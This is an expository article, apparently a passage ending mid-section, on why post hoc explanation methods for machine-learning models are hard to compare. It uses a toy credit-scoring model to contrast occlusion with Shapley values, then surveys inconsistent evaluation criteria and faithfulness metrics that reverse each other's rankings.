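# Why post hoc explanation methods are hard to rank against one another: missing thresholds, inconsistent criterion names and subjective user measures

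## What it takes to compare two explanation methods

A post hoc explanation method accounts for the outputs of a machine-learning model after training. Banks use machine-learning models to score loan applicants, and hospitals use them to read scans. Many of the most accurate of these models are deep neural networks with millions of learned parameters, and nobody can tell from the parameters why an applicant received a particular score. A post hoc method leaves the network unchanged and produces a simpler account of it, such as a short list of the inputs that raised the score.

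In *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*, Du, Liu and Hu (2018) contrast post hoc explanation with intrinsic interpretability, where developers build a model that people can read directly, such as a decision tree. Readable models may predict less accurately. Post hoc methods leave the model's accuracy unchanged, but their explanations are approximations and may misdescribe the model.

Researchers have proposed many post hoc explanation methods, and two of them often explain the same output differently. Researchers have no settled way to decide which explanation is better, or whether either is good enough to use. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) sorted the evaluation metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups and found that the field still lacks a standard protocol.

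### Kinds of explanation

Feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its influence on one output. A rationale is a set of important features without numbers, such as the few words in a review that are enough for a model to classify it as negative. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), which presents a framework covering 26 methods, treats such a set as a coarse attribution in which every feature is either in or out.

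A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. In Du and colleagues' example, a rejected mortgage applicant learns what income would have secured the loan. An example-based explanation presents other cases, such as past applicants with similar files and scores.

Different kinds of explanation are hard to compare because a formula that checks numbers cannot evaluate an explanation written as a sentence, such as one about a higher income. Two feature attributions should be the easiest pair to compare.

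### One credit score, two explanations

Take a small credit model with three features, each equal to 1 if the applicant has supplied it and 0 if not:

s = 0.6·max(x1, x2) + 0.2·x3

x1 and x2 are two interchangeable proofs of income, say a payslip and a tax return, and x3 is a clean payment record. Because the score uses the maximum of x1 and x2, either proof adds 0.6 and a second one adds nothing. An applicant with all three, written (1, 1, 1), scores 0.8, and an applicant with none scores 0.

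Occlusion, one of the simplest attribution methods, replaces one feature at a time with a reference value, in this case 0, and records how far the output falls. In the notation of Covert and colleagues the attribution of feature i is

a_i = u(D) − u(D \ {i})

where D is the full set of features and u(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. Without the payslip the tax return still earns the 0.6, so the score stays at 0.8 and the payslip gets 0. The tax return gets 0 for the same reason. Without the clean record the score falls to 0.6, so x3 gets 0.2.

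The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes it as the average marginal effect of including an input, over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. The payslip, the tax return and the clean record can be added in six orders. The payslip raises the score by 0.6 in the three orders where it comes before the tax return and adds nothing in the other three, so its average is 0.3. The tax return has the same average. The clean record adds 0.2 in every order.

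| Method | x1 (payslip) | x2 (tax return) | x3 (clean record) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Shapley values | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Neither row contains a mistake. They differ only because the bank's formula takes a maximum, which lets one proof of income substitute for the other. If the bank used 0.3·x1 + 0.3·x2 + 0.2·x3 instead, the same applicant would still score 0.8 and both methods would return (0.3, 0.3, 0.2).

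Several researchers would side with the Shapley values. Shrikumar and colleagues use a network with two inputs, both switched on, where switching off either one leaves the output unchanged, to show that occlusion-type methods can underestimate features whose contribution has reached its maximum. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) creates the same situation by generating two features that each produce as much output alone as they do together, and argues that a sound method should attribute the output equally to both. Occlusion treats the payslip and the tax return equally, but it gives both zero, which leaves 0.6 of the 0.8 points unexplained.

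Occlusion can also be justified. Covert and colleagues trace the removal of features back to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two situations that are identical except that a factor is present in one and absent in the other. An applicant who wonders whether she can leave out her payslip needs this comparison, which shows that her score would change by 0. She would be wrong to read the Shapley value of 0.3 as the amount her score would drop. For an auditor who wants to know whether the score depends on income at all, the Shapley values are more useful because they indicate that it does. The two occlusion values of 0 suggest that income is irrelevant, although the score drops to 0.2 for an applicant with neither document.

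We can't call one explanation method better than another until somebody states what the explanation is for. Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017) similarly argue in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that different methods may suit different tasks, and that anyone who wants to measure their quality must first define the goal.

### Why there is no answer key

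Developers test an ordinary classifier against labelled examples, but explanations have no such labels. Suppose a loan officer cannot see the model's formula and receives only the occlusion result, (0, 0, 0.2). A lending model that gives no weight to proof of income seems odd. The result may fail to reflect that either document can substitute for the other, or the bank's model may really disregard income. A model with the formula 0.6 + 0.2·x3 would give every applicant at least 0.6. It would also give this applicant 0.8 and produce the same occlusion result, but in that case the result would correctly describe a bad model.

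Du and colleagues call it extremely hard to tell whether an unexpected explanation comes from a misbehaving model or a limitation of the explanation method. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) describes the same ambiguity as a central obstacle to designing attribution methods, and credits the observation to a 2017 paper by Sundararajan and colleagues. Dembinsky and colleagues set out the four combinations of a sound or flawed model with a faithful or unfaithful explanation. Someone who judges an explanation by how plausible it looks reaches the right conclusion only when the model is sound and the explanation is faithful. In the other three cases, that person may lose trust in a model that works or, worse, gain trust in one that does not.

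Explanation methods are hard to compare reliably by how their results look, though it is tempting to try, especially with images. Ancona and colleagues compare heatmaps for a handwritten zero. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from a blank input to the real one, gives high attributions to the empty middle of the digit, and occlusion does not. A viewer might prefer Integrated Gradients because its heatmap is less scattered and because an empty middle is good evidence for a zero. But this preference relies on how a person recognises a zero, and the network may do it differently.

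The loan officer could run more tests. With three features there are only eight combinations of present and absent, and trying them all would reveal the maximum. But the number of combinations doubles with each added feature and passes a million at twenty. A complete list would not settle the dispute either, because everything about the credit model above is already known and two reasonable methods still reduce it to different numbers.

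### How often methods disagree, and how people choose

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods in their daily work. Almost always, 22 of them ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. The researchers recruited them through explainability groups and mailing lists at three American companies, so the figures describe committed users, not the profession at large. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods were not directly comparable. They looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. By that standard the two credit explanations clearly disagree, because the clean record ranks first in one and last in the other.

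Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement among six methods on four datasets. Two of the methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, perturb the input. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs around one case, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values. The other four, including Integrated Gradients, use gradients, which are the rates at which the output changes with each input. One dataset, COMPAS, has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, whom the model classifies as at high or low risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple cases, meaning that features ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other.

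Agreement varied widely by data and method. On photographs cut into segments, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. At the level of single pixels, Integrated Gradients and another gradient method, SmoothGrad, had a correlation of 0.001. On the tabular data, disagreement was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, a much simpler model. That fits the credit example, where the two methods coincide when the formula is a plain sum.

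In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants, 12 of them from the earlier interviews, pairs of explanations picked for strong disagreement and asked which one they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the pairs that included it, and Gradient times Input in 7.0%. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recently its paper had appeared. Another 32% cited a match with the participant's intuition, and 23% a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. None of these reasons tests whether the explanation describes the model correctly, and relying on intuition can lead people to reject an explanation that is accurate but strange.

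In the same study, 86% of respondents used ad hoc heuristics or did not know how to resolve disagreements, but this figure covers only the 14 people who said they had met disagreement in their own work. Seven of them followed personal rules, five had no clear procedure, and two proposed a metric such as fidelity. This sample is enough to show that the habit exists, but too small to show how common it is.

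*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) tries to make explanation methods agree by letting developers control the amount of disagreement while they train the model. Agreement is convenient for users, but it is weak evidence of correctness. Shrikumar and colleagues give an example network in which occlusion and the plain gradient both assign zero to two inputs that plainly matter, and they count both methods as failures.

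### Three levels of evaluation

If neither intuition nor consensus can settle which explanation method is better, researchers have to test them. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts the possible tests into three levels, and most later work uses its terms.

- **Application-grounded evaluation** puts the explanation in front of its intended users on their real task. Doctors make diagnoses with its help, or loan officers decide on real files, and the researcher counts the errors they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that explanations written by people should serve as a baseline. Such studies give the strongest evidence and cost the most.
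- **Human-grounded evaluation** keeps people but simplifies the task, so that lay participants can take part. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or say what would have to change for the output to change.
- **Functionally grounded evaluation** uses no people. A program computes a formal stand-in for quality, for example how much the output falls when it removes the features with the highest attributions.

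Tests that use proxies instead of people are only as good as the proxies' connection to results with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such tests, which they call functionally grounded evaluation, most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model in question. They list as an open problem which proxies suit which real applications. They suggested building a large table of real tasks against methods, recording how well each method served each task, and looking for the factors behind the pattern, but acknowledged that every cell would require an evaluation in a real application. Dembinsky and colleagues also note that an explanation's technical correctness and its plausibility to people do not necessarily go together.

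Suppose one team evaluates occlusion on the credit model, another evaluates Shapley values, and a bank wants to know which to buy. If the first team reports stability and the second reports faithfulness, the bank can't rank the two methods. The teams need to use the same criterion. They also need the same metric, because "faithfulness" can refer to many formulas, and a team may remove features one at a time or in groups and replace them with zeros or average values. If the evaluations involve people, the participants must be comparable, because results from ten experienced loan officers and two hundred students are not interchangeable. Even in a fair comparison, scores of 0.7 and 0.6 show only which method did better. Both methods may still be useless for lending, and the bank can't tell unless it knows what the values on the scale mean.

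### A survey of the surveys

Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022), in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, looked for criteria that would support such a comparison. They searched research databases for articles with the keyword "explanation method" or "trust" and found 250. After reading the abstracts, they discarded 214 that did not deal with evaluation and kept the nine surveys among the remaining 36. They found three more surveys in the reference lists of those nine and another three among articles that cited them. The total is fifteen, as their abstract and table state, although their account of the selection gives fourteen. The fifteen appeared between 2017 and 2021 and include Doshi-Velez and Kim. Together they cover between 739 and 2,750 articles, depending on how much their sources overlap.

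Löfström and colleagues found that the field concentrates on evaluations with people, but their choice of keywords may have shaped this result. They dropped terms such as "evaluation" and "metrics" because these narrowed the results, whereas "trust" naturally brings in research on users. The large number of publications on computed metrics that Dembinsky and colleagues later collected is another reason to read the finding with caution.

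Löfström and colleagues argue that explanation methods are hard to compare because researchers designed the existing criteria to assess one method at a time, and it isn't clear how to use them to compare two. No criterion is generally accepted, so each researcher picks one and decides what level is sufficient. The surveys they reviewed gave no threshold for any of the eleven groups of criteria they drew from them. Researchers in different disciplines also use different names for the same criterion. Many studies ask a small, selected group of users how satisfied they are, and some proposed user criteria, such as curiosity and expectation, come with no description of how to measure them. Löfström and colleagues write that this emphasis on subjective criteria makes comparative evaluation seem almost impossible. They want to keep those criteria, which they consider crucial for judging a single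 method, but for comparisons they propose measuring appropriate trust, which is how well users follow a model's correct outputs and reject its wrong ones.

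## One criterion with many names, one name with many criteria

Löfström and colleagues describe how researchers use several names for one criterion and one name for several criteria. Because of the synonyms, a bank that searches for studies of "fidelity" may miss one on "faithfulness". Using one name for different criteria does more harm, because it makes results look comparable when they are not. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), Subhash, Chen and colleagues surveyed the formulas that researchers use to evaluate explanations and found both problems. They write that what one paper calls "robustness" another may call "stability" or even "fidelity".

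### Five names for faithfulness

Faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects the model's behaviour, is also called fidelity, correctness, soundness and descriptive accuracy. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, examined 361 papers from twelve computer science conferences. They chose "correctness" and explained it as the explanation's "descriptive accuracy", to distinguish it from the model's predictive accuracy. Löfström and colleagues prefer "fidelity", as do Dembinsky and colleagues. "Soundness" appears in a 2021 survey by Zhou and colleagues.

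Dembinsky and colleagues compiled a table of 30 reviews of the field and list criteria for 16 of them. Usage is split fairly evenly among three names, with six reviews using "fidelity", five "faithfulness" and three "correctness". The other two use none of these words. One lists reliability and consistency, and the other lists similarity, exactness and fruitfulness. The lists range from one criterion to twelve. The distinction between a criterion and a metric also varies. The table lists ten metrics and no criteria for Löfström and colleagues, who describe their own result as eleven criteria.

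The five names are not perfect synonyms either. Zhou and colleagues treat soundness as only one part of fidelity, with completeness as the other. Nauta and colleagues treat correctness and completeness as separate criteria, which they sum up as "nothing but the truth" and "the whole truth". Dembinsky and colleagues also cite older papers that define fidelity as the capacity to capture all the information in the model, which is closer to completeness.

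The difference matters for the credit model from the previous section, s = 0.6·max(x1, x2) + 0.2·x3. For the applicant with a payslip, a tax return and a clean record, occlusion gives (0, 0, 0.2). This explanation is sound, because each number correctly describes what happens when one item is missing. But it is incomplete, because it leaves out the 0.6 points the applicant earns by proving her income. If a researcher correctly reports that occlusion has high soundness here, a reader who takes that to mean "high fidelity" may be wrong.

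### What counts as complete

In feature attribution research, completeness often means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the actual input and the reference input. The applicant's Shapley values meet this criterion because they add up to the full difference of 0.8, while her occlusion attributions total only 0.2.

Shrikumar and colleagues call this property summation to delta, and game theorists call it efficiency. Dembinsky and colleagues, however, use "efficiency" for how quickly a method computes an explanation and how many kinds of model it can handle. Shapley values are always efficient in the game theorists' sense, but they can be very slow to compute when a model has many features.

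Nauta and colleagues use completeness more broadly and divide it into two kinds. Reasoning-completeness is how much of the model's internal workings the explanation describes. The bank's formula would be fully reasoning-complete, but the Shapley values are not, because (0.3, 0.3, 0.2) doesn't show that the formula takes a maximum. Output-completeness is how well the explanation covers the model's output, including its agreement with the model's predictions. The Shapley values add up exactly, yet a loan officer who subtracts the payslip's 0.3 to predict the score without it will be wrong.

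*EXCODER* (2026), on time series classification, measures output-completeness with preservation and deletion checks, which test whether the prediction stays the same when only the highlighted parts of the input remain and whether it changes when those parts are removed. In *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), completeness is an attribute that users rate on a questionnaire, along with usefulness and sufficiency of detail. An applicant who knows nothing about the maximum could easily rate the occlusion result as complete. "Complete" can describe a sum, a description of the model, the result of a deletion test or a user's opinion, and an explanation can be complete in one of these senses but not the others.

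### Consistency, stability and robustness

These three words cause even more trouble because some authors swap their meanings. The explanations of three applicants to the same credit model show how:

| Applicant | Score | Occlusion | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three items (1, 1, 1) | 0.8 | (0, 0, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.3, 0.2) |
| No tax return (1, 0, 1) | 0.8 | (0.6, 0, 0.2) | (0.6, 0, 0.2) |
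| Clean record only (0, 0, 1) | 0.2 | (0, 0, 0.2) | (0, 0, 0.2) |

For Nauta and colleagues, consistency means "Identical inputs should have identical explanations". Occlusion meets this requirement because it involves no randomness. Löfström and colleagues call this property stability, or identity. They use "consistency", along with "separability", for a different requirement: "Non-identical instances should not have identical explanations." Occlusion fails this one because it gives (0, 0, 0.2) both to the applicant with every document, who scores 0.8, and to the one with only a clean record, who scores 0.2. The Shapley values for these two applicants differ. Two researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether occlusion is consistent, and both be right under the definitions they used.

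Other authors use "consistency" to compare explanations across models. Dembinsky and colleagues trace this meaning to Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec, who expect models trained on the same data to receive similar explanations. Nauta and colleagues include a stricter version called implementation invariance, which requires the explanations of two models to match if the models give the same output for every input. Any method that uses only outputs, such as occlusion, meets this requirement automatically. The requirement is debatable for methods that use a model's internals, because two models can compute the same outputs in different ways. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore leave comparisons between models out of their definition. This seems right for an auditor who wants to know how a particular model works inside, but an applicant who cares only about her score has more reason to expect the same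 explanation for two models that always agree.

Stability can also mean that similar inputs receive similar explanations, which Nauta and colleagues call continuity. *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics* is about a different property, how sensitive explanations are to randomness in training. A method could give identical results every time it explains one model and still give a different explanation when developers retrain that model with a different random seed.

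"Robustness" is also confusing because it can describe either the model or the explanation. Löfström and colleagues define it by how much small changes in the input alter the model's prediction, while Subhash and colleagues define it by how much those changes alter the explanation. If the first applicant in the table withdraws her tax return, her score stays at 0.8 but both explanations change, so the model is robust to the change and the explanations are not. Dembinsky and colleagues adopted the word "continuity" to reduce this confusion.

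These changes should not count against the two methods. Once the tax return is gone, the payslip becomes indispensable, and a faithful explanation has to reflect that. Yet Nauta and colleagues define continuity to mean that small variations in the input should not change the explanation much when the model's response is nearly identical, and with three yes-or-no features, one missing document is the smallest possible variation. Subhash and colleagues also warn that a strict limit on how fast explanations may change makes them insensitive to all small changes in the input, even those that alter the prediction. They recommend making explanations as robust as they can be while remaining faithful.

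Researchers who agree on the meaning may still choose different formulas. Subhash and colleagues put several into a common notation, where E(x) is the explanation of input x and x′ is any input within a distance r of x:

max-sensitivity = max ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖

local stability = max ( ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖ )

Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation within a set distance of the input. Local stability divides the change by the distance between the inputs, so a limit on it rules out abrupt jumps between almost identical inputs, whereas a limit on max-sensitivity permits them if they are small enough. Another formula takes the average change instead of the maximum, so that a few unusual inputs do not determine the result.

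The size of the attributions also affects both formulas above. When the applicant withdraws her tax return, the occlusion explanation moves by 0.6 and the Shapley explanation by about 0.42. If a developer multiplied the Shapley values by 100 to show them as percentage points, the explanation would move by about 42 and seem far less stable. Subhash and colleagues describe a relative version that uses percentage changes, but an increase from zero has no finite percentage. In the credit example, the payslip's Shapley value doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, while its occlusion value rises from 0 to 0.6.

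Subhash and colleagues also use "sensitivity" for the opposite of robustness, which makes low sensitivity sound desirable. But when researchers change the model instead of the input, they want high sensitivity. One test replaces a network's learned parameters with random ones and compares the explanations before and after. If a method's explanations barely change, they describe little of what the network learned.

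### Where the names come from

Some of the variation comes from separate research communities. Löfström and colleagues had to collect literature from computer science, social science, business and marketing, and decision science. Researchers who study users, for example, treat completeness as something a person can rate, while those who design attribution methods define it as an equation.

Authors also name criteria after whatever metric they have at hand. Dembinsky and colleagues observe that researchers usually introduce a metric in the same paper as a new explanation method, not in a separate publication. Nothing obliges them to use a name from another paper. Because the field lacks a common vocabulary, Dembinsky and colleagues could not rely on keywords in titles and abstracts to find metrics. They looked mainly for surveys and then followed the references, finding 317 of their 362 publications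 in this second stage.

Subhash and colleagues note that authors often use "property" and "evaluation metric" as synonyms. Löfström and colleagues include monotonicity and feature importance in their fidelity group, although monotonicity is a specific pattern to test for and feature importance is a kind of explanation. Quantus, a software library of evaluation metrics, sorts some of its metrics by qualities such as faithfulness and robustness, and others under headings such as "localization" and "randomization", which describe what the test does.

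Naming a criterion after a test can lead people to claim too much. A localization metric checks whether an explanation highlights the part of an image that people marked as relevant. Dembinsky and colleagues classify such metrics as measures of plausibility, because a model may rely on the background instead of the marked object. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) compares two image models, one of which had better localization scores. Faithfulness metrics did not rank the two models consistently, so the better localization was evidence only of closer agreement with the marked regions.

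### Three attempts at order

Besides the eleven groups of Löfström and colleagues, two other schemes organize the criteria. Nauta and colleagues proposed twelve properties, called Co-12 because their names all begin with "Co". Dembinsky and colleagues defined seven criteria, which they call desiderata, for the VXAI framework, short for the evaluation of explainable AI. The following table matches the three schemes by definition, not by name. A dash means a scheme has no counterpart.

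| Idea | Löfström and colleagues | Nauta and colleagues | Dembinsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation is true of the model | Fidelity | Correctness | Fidelity |
| The explanation leaves nothing out | – | Completeness | Fidelity |
| Identical inputs get identical explanations | Stability (identity) | Consistency | Consistency |
| Similar inputs get similar explanations | – | Continuity | Continuity |
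| Different cases get different explanations | Consistency (separability) | Contrastivity | Plausibility |
| The explanation is short and simple | – | Compactness, covariate complexity | Parsimony |
| The explanation fits people's knowledge | – | Coherence | Plausibility |
| The explanation fits the user's needs | – | Context | Plausibility, for the most part |
| Explanations cover many cases | Representativeness | – | Coverage |
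| The method is fast and works on many models | – | – | Efficiency |
| Format, stated certainty, user control | – | Composition, confidence, controllability | – |
| The input resembles the training data | Novelty | – | – |
| Users are satisfied and trust appropriately | Explanation satisfaction, appropriate trust | – | – |
| The model itself is good | Performance, fairness, privacy, reliability (robustness) | – | – |

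In all three schemes, an explanation should be true of the model, and the same input should always produce the same explanation. All three also include the idea that different cases need different explanations, although contrastivity is broader than the other entries in its row and includes questions such as why the model did not give another output.

Many of the gaps come from differences in scope. Löfström and colleagues treat the model, the explanation and the user as three aspects of quality, so their list includes the model's accuracy and the user's trust. Nauta and colleagues exclude the quality of the model. Dembinsky and colleagues include only criteria that a program can measure without people, so they leave out controllability, which depends on a user interacting with the explanation.

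Other gaps are harder to justify, such as the lack of a group for continuity in Löfström and colleagues' list. A bank that used the list as a checklist would not check whether two nearly identical applicants receive similar explanations. The list draws on fifteen surveys but has less support than that number suggests. Four of the five criteria for the explanation itself come from a single survey, by Carvalho and colleagues (2019). Löfström and colleagues recommend four criteria for comparing methods, including fidelity, on the grounds that more than half of the surveys mention them. But their own table lists only seven surveys for fidelity and nine for fairness, which they do not recommend.

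The VXAI framework is the most detailed of the three. It condenses more than 400 metrics, many of them minor variants, into 41 groups. Dembinsky and colleagues classify each group by the criteria it serves, the kinds of explanation it suits and how far it interferes with the model or data. Of the 41 groups, 32 serve only one criterion. Fidelity has the most groups, with 18 that measure it directly and three that measure it in part. Consistency and coverage have two each, and efficiency has one. Dembinsky and colleagues think these three criteria need fewer metrics because they are easier to quantify.

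### What merging loses

Dembinsky and colleagues merged correctness and completeness into fidelity because the two are hard to evaluate separately. They also argue that an explanation lacking either one misrepresents the model. For example, a heatmap is misleading if it shows only one of several relevant features, or if it adds irrelevant ones. Their argument works well for a catalogue of metrics, but less well for someone choosing an explanation method. Subhash and colleagues compare a loan applicant with a scientist who studies how proteins interact. The applicant needs a list without false positives, since she will waste effort if she acts on a feature that makes no difference. The scientist can rule out false positives using her knowledge of the subject, and would rather see too many features than miss an important one. Neither of them could choose a method from a single fidelity score,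 because it combines correctness and completeness.

Moving contrastivity under plausibility can also hide a fault in an explanation method. Occlusion gives the same explanation for the applicant with every document and the one with only a clean record. This counts against plausibility because it surprises people, but the explanation also leaves out real differences in how the model treated the two applicants. A developer who regards plausibility as a matter of human taste might ignore this fault. Nauta and colleagues make it easier to notice by placing contrastivity among the properties that concern an explanation's content.

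Continuity in the VXAI framework covers both harmless variations and deliberate manipulation. An earlier benchmark by Belaid and colleagues separates these as stability and fragility. The distinction is useful because a method may be steady under random noise even though an attacker can find a small change that alters its explanation. Stability would suit a measure of the average effect of random changes on the explanation, while fragility would suit a measure of the maximum effect.

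Subhash and colleagues reduce the list further, to robustness, faithfulness, complexity and homogeneity. Homogeneity means that explanations are equally good for different groups of people. None of the three longer schemes has a criterion for it, although a bank would want to know whether its explanations were more faithful for men than for women.

The 41 metric groups also merge separate proposals. One group, guided perturbation fidelity, combines proposals from 75 publications. Its metrics change features in an order set by the explanation and measure the effect on the output. Dembinsky and colleagues grouped metrics by what they measure and how, without comparing them experimentally. They leave open when metrics agree and when they contradict one another, so two metrics from the same group may still rank explanations differently.

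Papers that use the same scheme can still define its criteria differently. *EXCODER* uses the Co-12 names but assesses coherence by checking whether different explanation methods agree, whereas Nauta and colleagues define coherence as agreement with prior knowledge and beliefs. For the applicant with all three items, occlusion and Shapley values disagree, so an agreement check would give the pair a low score even if a loan officer found the Shapley explanation reasonable.

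### A card for every metric

Metrics themselves can share names. In *Evaluating the necessity of the multiple metrics for assessing explainable AI*, Pawlicki, Pawlicka and colleagues (2024) reviewed metrics and tried them out on explanation methods in cybersecurity. They concluded that the large number of metrics improves understanding but also brings "metric duplication, inefficacy, and confusion". According to Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Pawlicki and colleagues identified close to a hundred metrics and found that several papers used identical names for different procedures, while some papers measured the same property under different names. Two published scores may therefore not be comparable even when their metrics have the same name.

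Gipiškis and Kurasova went through eleven surveys and found that researchers often introduce metrics without stating which property they measure or when the results are valid. They propose that anyone who publishes a new metric should fill in an XAI Evaluation Card, modelled on the cards that developers already use to document models. It has twelve fields in four sections:

- **Identity:** the metric's name, the properties it targets, with references for their definitions, and its level of evaluation in Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme.
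- **Scope and context:** the models, data and kinds of explanation it applies to, and the assumptions it makes.
- **Implementation and validation:** whether code is available, evidence that the metric works, known failures, and "gaming risk", meaning ways to score well without a better explanation.
- **Relationships and limitations:** other metrics for the same property, what to do when they disagree, and when not to use the metric.

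The request for definitions would help with several of the confusions above. An author claiming to measure consistency would have to cite a source, and readers could see whether the metric compares identical inputs, different inputs or different models. The field for gaming risk is also useful, because authors have little incentive to publicise ways to cheat on their own metric.

However, the card has no field for the formula, and the worked example, Deletion AUC, shows why it needs one. This metric removes the most important features step by step and takes the area under the curve of the model's confidence. If the explanation has found the right features, confidence should fall quickly and the area should be small. Gipiškis and Kurasova write that a method could get a high score by choosing features whose removal makes confidence drop, so they evidently treat high as good. Someone who calculates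 the area as the name suggests would get a low number for the same explanation. Without a formula or a statement of which direction is better, two people could read the same card and rank two methods in opposite orders.

The example also gives the target property as "Faithfulness / Fidelity". Gipiškis and Kurasova acknowledge that the card provides no taxonomy "for aligning differently-named concepts across studies", and use these two words to illustrate the problem. They call the card a minimal standard and suggest that later versions could include formal references to properties. They have not yet tested whether authors fill it in accurately or whether it helps readers compare studies. The card is meant for papers that introduce a metric, so a researcher who applies an existing metric with different settings would not have to complete one.

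*"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) made a similar proposal earlier. It suggests a "nutrition label" that would list an explanation's purpose and its scores for accuracy, elaborateness, faithfulness and interpretability. Food labels work because everyone measures a gram of sugar the same way. Faithfulness has no standard unit, so the label would also need to include the formula. Both proposals would benefit from Subhash and colleagues' approach of rewriting formulas in one notation. Researchers could then see that two metrics called "stability" measure different things, even without agreeing on which one should keep the name.

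## How faithfulness metrics reverse each other's rankings

Two teams can define faithfulness in the same words and still rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, because they calculate it differently. Most faithfulness metrics involve changing part of the input, measuring how the model's score changes and comparing that change with the explanation. They differ in which parts of the input they change and what counts as a good result.

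### Six formulas

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, proposed two metrics for rationales. Let s(x) be the score that the model gives its original prediction, and R the set of features in the rationale:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls when the rationale is removed. A large fall is good because it means the model depended on those features. Sufficiency is how far the score falls when only the rationale is kept, so a small fall is good. To apply the formulas to a feature attribution, DeYoung and colleagues treat the k features with the highest attributions as the rationale. They either set k to the average length of the rationales that people marked or average the results over several lengths, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

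Infidelity tests the attributions themselves and not only their order. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it for attributions a and a change I to the input:

infidelity = average of ( a·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )²

The term a·I is the change in score that the attributions predict, and the term in square brackets is the actual change. When the perturbation I removes features whose value is 1, a·I is the sum of their attributions. Lower infidelity is better. The user of the metric chooses which perturbations to average over.

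Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use the same two quantities but correlate them, over sets S that all have the same number of features:

faithfulness correlation = corr( sum of a_i for i in S, s(x) − s(x without S) )

A high correlation is good. Attributions achieve one when they are large where the actual falls are large, even if the numbers are on the wrong scale.

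The deletion and insertion curves come from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, a paper on image classifiers. Deletion, the metric on Gipiškis and Kurasova's example card, removes the most important pixels first. Insertion starts without the image and adds pixels in the same order. Each metric is the area under the curve of the model's score:

deletion = area under s(x without the top k), for k = 0 to all

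insertion = area under s(the top k alone), for k = 0 to all

A low deletion score is good, and so is a high insertion score, because the model's score should recover early as features are added back. Both metrics use only the order in which the explanation ranks the features.

### The same applicant under each metric

The credit model from the earlier sections, s = 0.6·max(x1, x2) + 0.2·x3, is simple enough that all six can be calculated by hand. For the applicant with a payslip, a tax return and a clean record, the Shapley values are (0.3, 0.3, 0.2) and occlusion gives (0, 0, 0.2). "Removing" a feature means setting it to 0. When two features tie in the ranking, either order gives the same result.

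| Metric | Setting | Shapley values | Occlusion | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Top feature | 0 | 0.2 | Occlusion |
| | Top two | 0.6 | 0.2 | Shapley |
| Sufficiency (low is good) | Top feature | 0.2 | 0.6 | Shapley |
| | Top two | 0.2 | 0 | Occlusion |
| Infidelity (low is good) | Remove one at a time | 0.06 | 0 | Occlusion |
| | Remove two at a time | 0.06 | 0.12 | Shapley |
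| | Remove all three together | 0 | 0.36 | Shapley |
| Faithfulness correlation (high is good) | Sets of one | −1 | +1 | Occlusion |
| | Sets of two | +1 | −1 | Shapley |
| Deletion (low is good) | | 0.47 | 0.53 | Shapley |
| Insertion (high is good) | | 0.53 | 0.47 | Shapley |

The Shapley values rank the payslip as the top feature. Removing it leaves the score of 0.8 unchanged, so comprehensiveness is 0. The payslip alone gives 0.6, so sufficiency is 0.2, which is good because lower is better. Occlusion's top feature is the clean record. Removing it lowers the score by 0.2, so comprehensiveness is 0.2, but the clean record alone gives only 0.2, so sufficiency is 0.6. For the top feature, occlusion therefore ranks first on comprehensiveness and the Shapley values rank first on sufficiency.

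With two features in the rationale, both metrics reverse their rankings. The Shapley values select the payslip and the tax return, and removing both lowers the model's output by 0.6. Occlusion selects the clean record and one of the documents, which together give the full output of 0.8.

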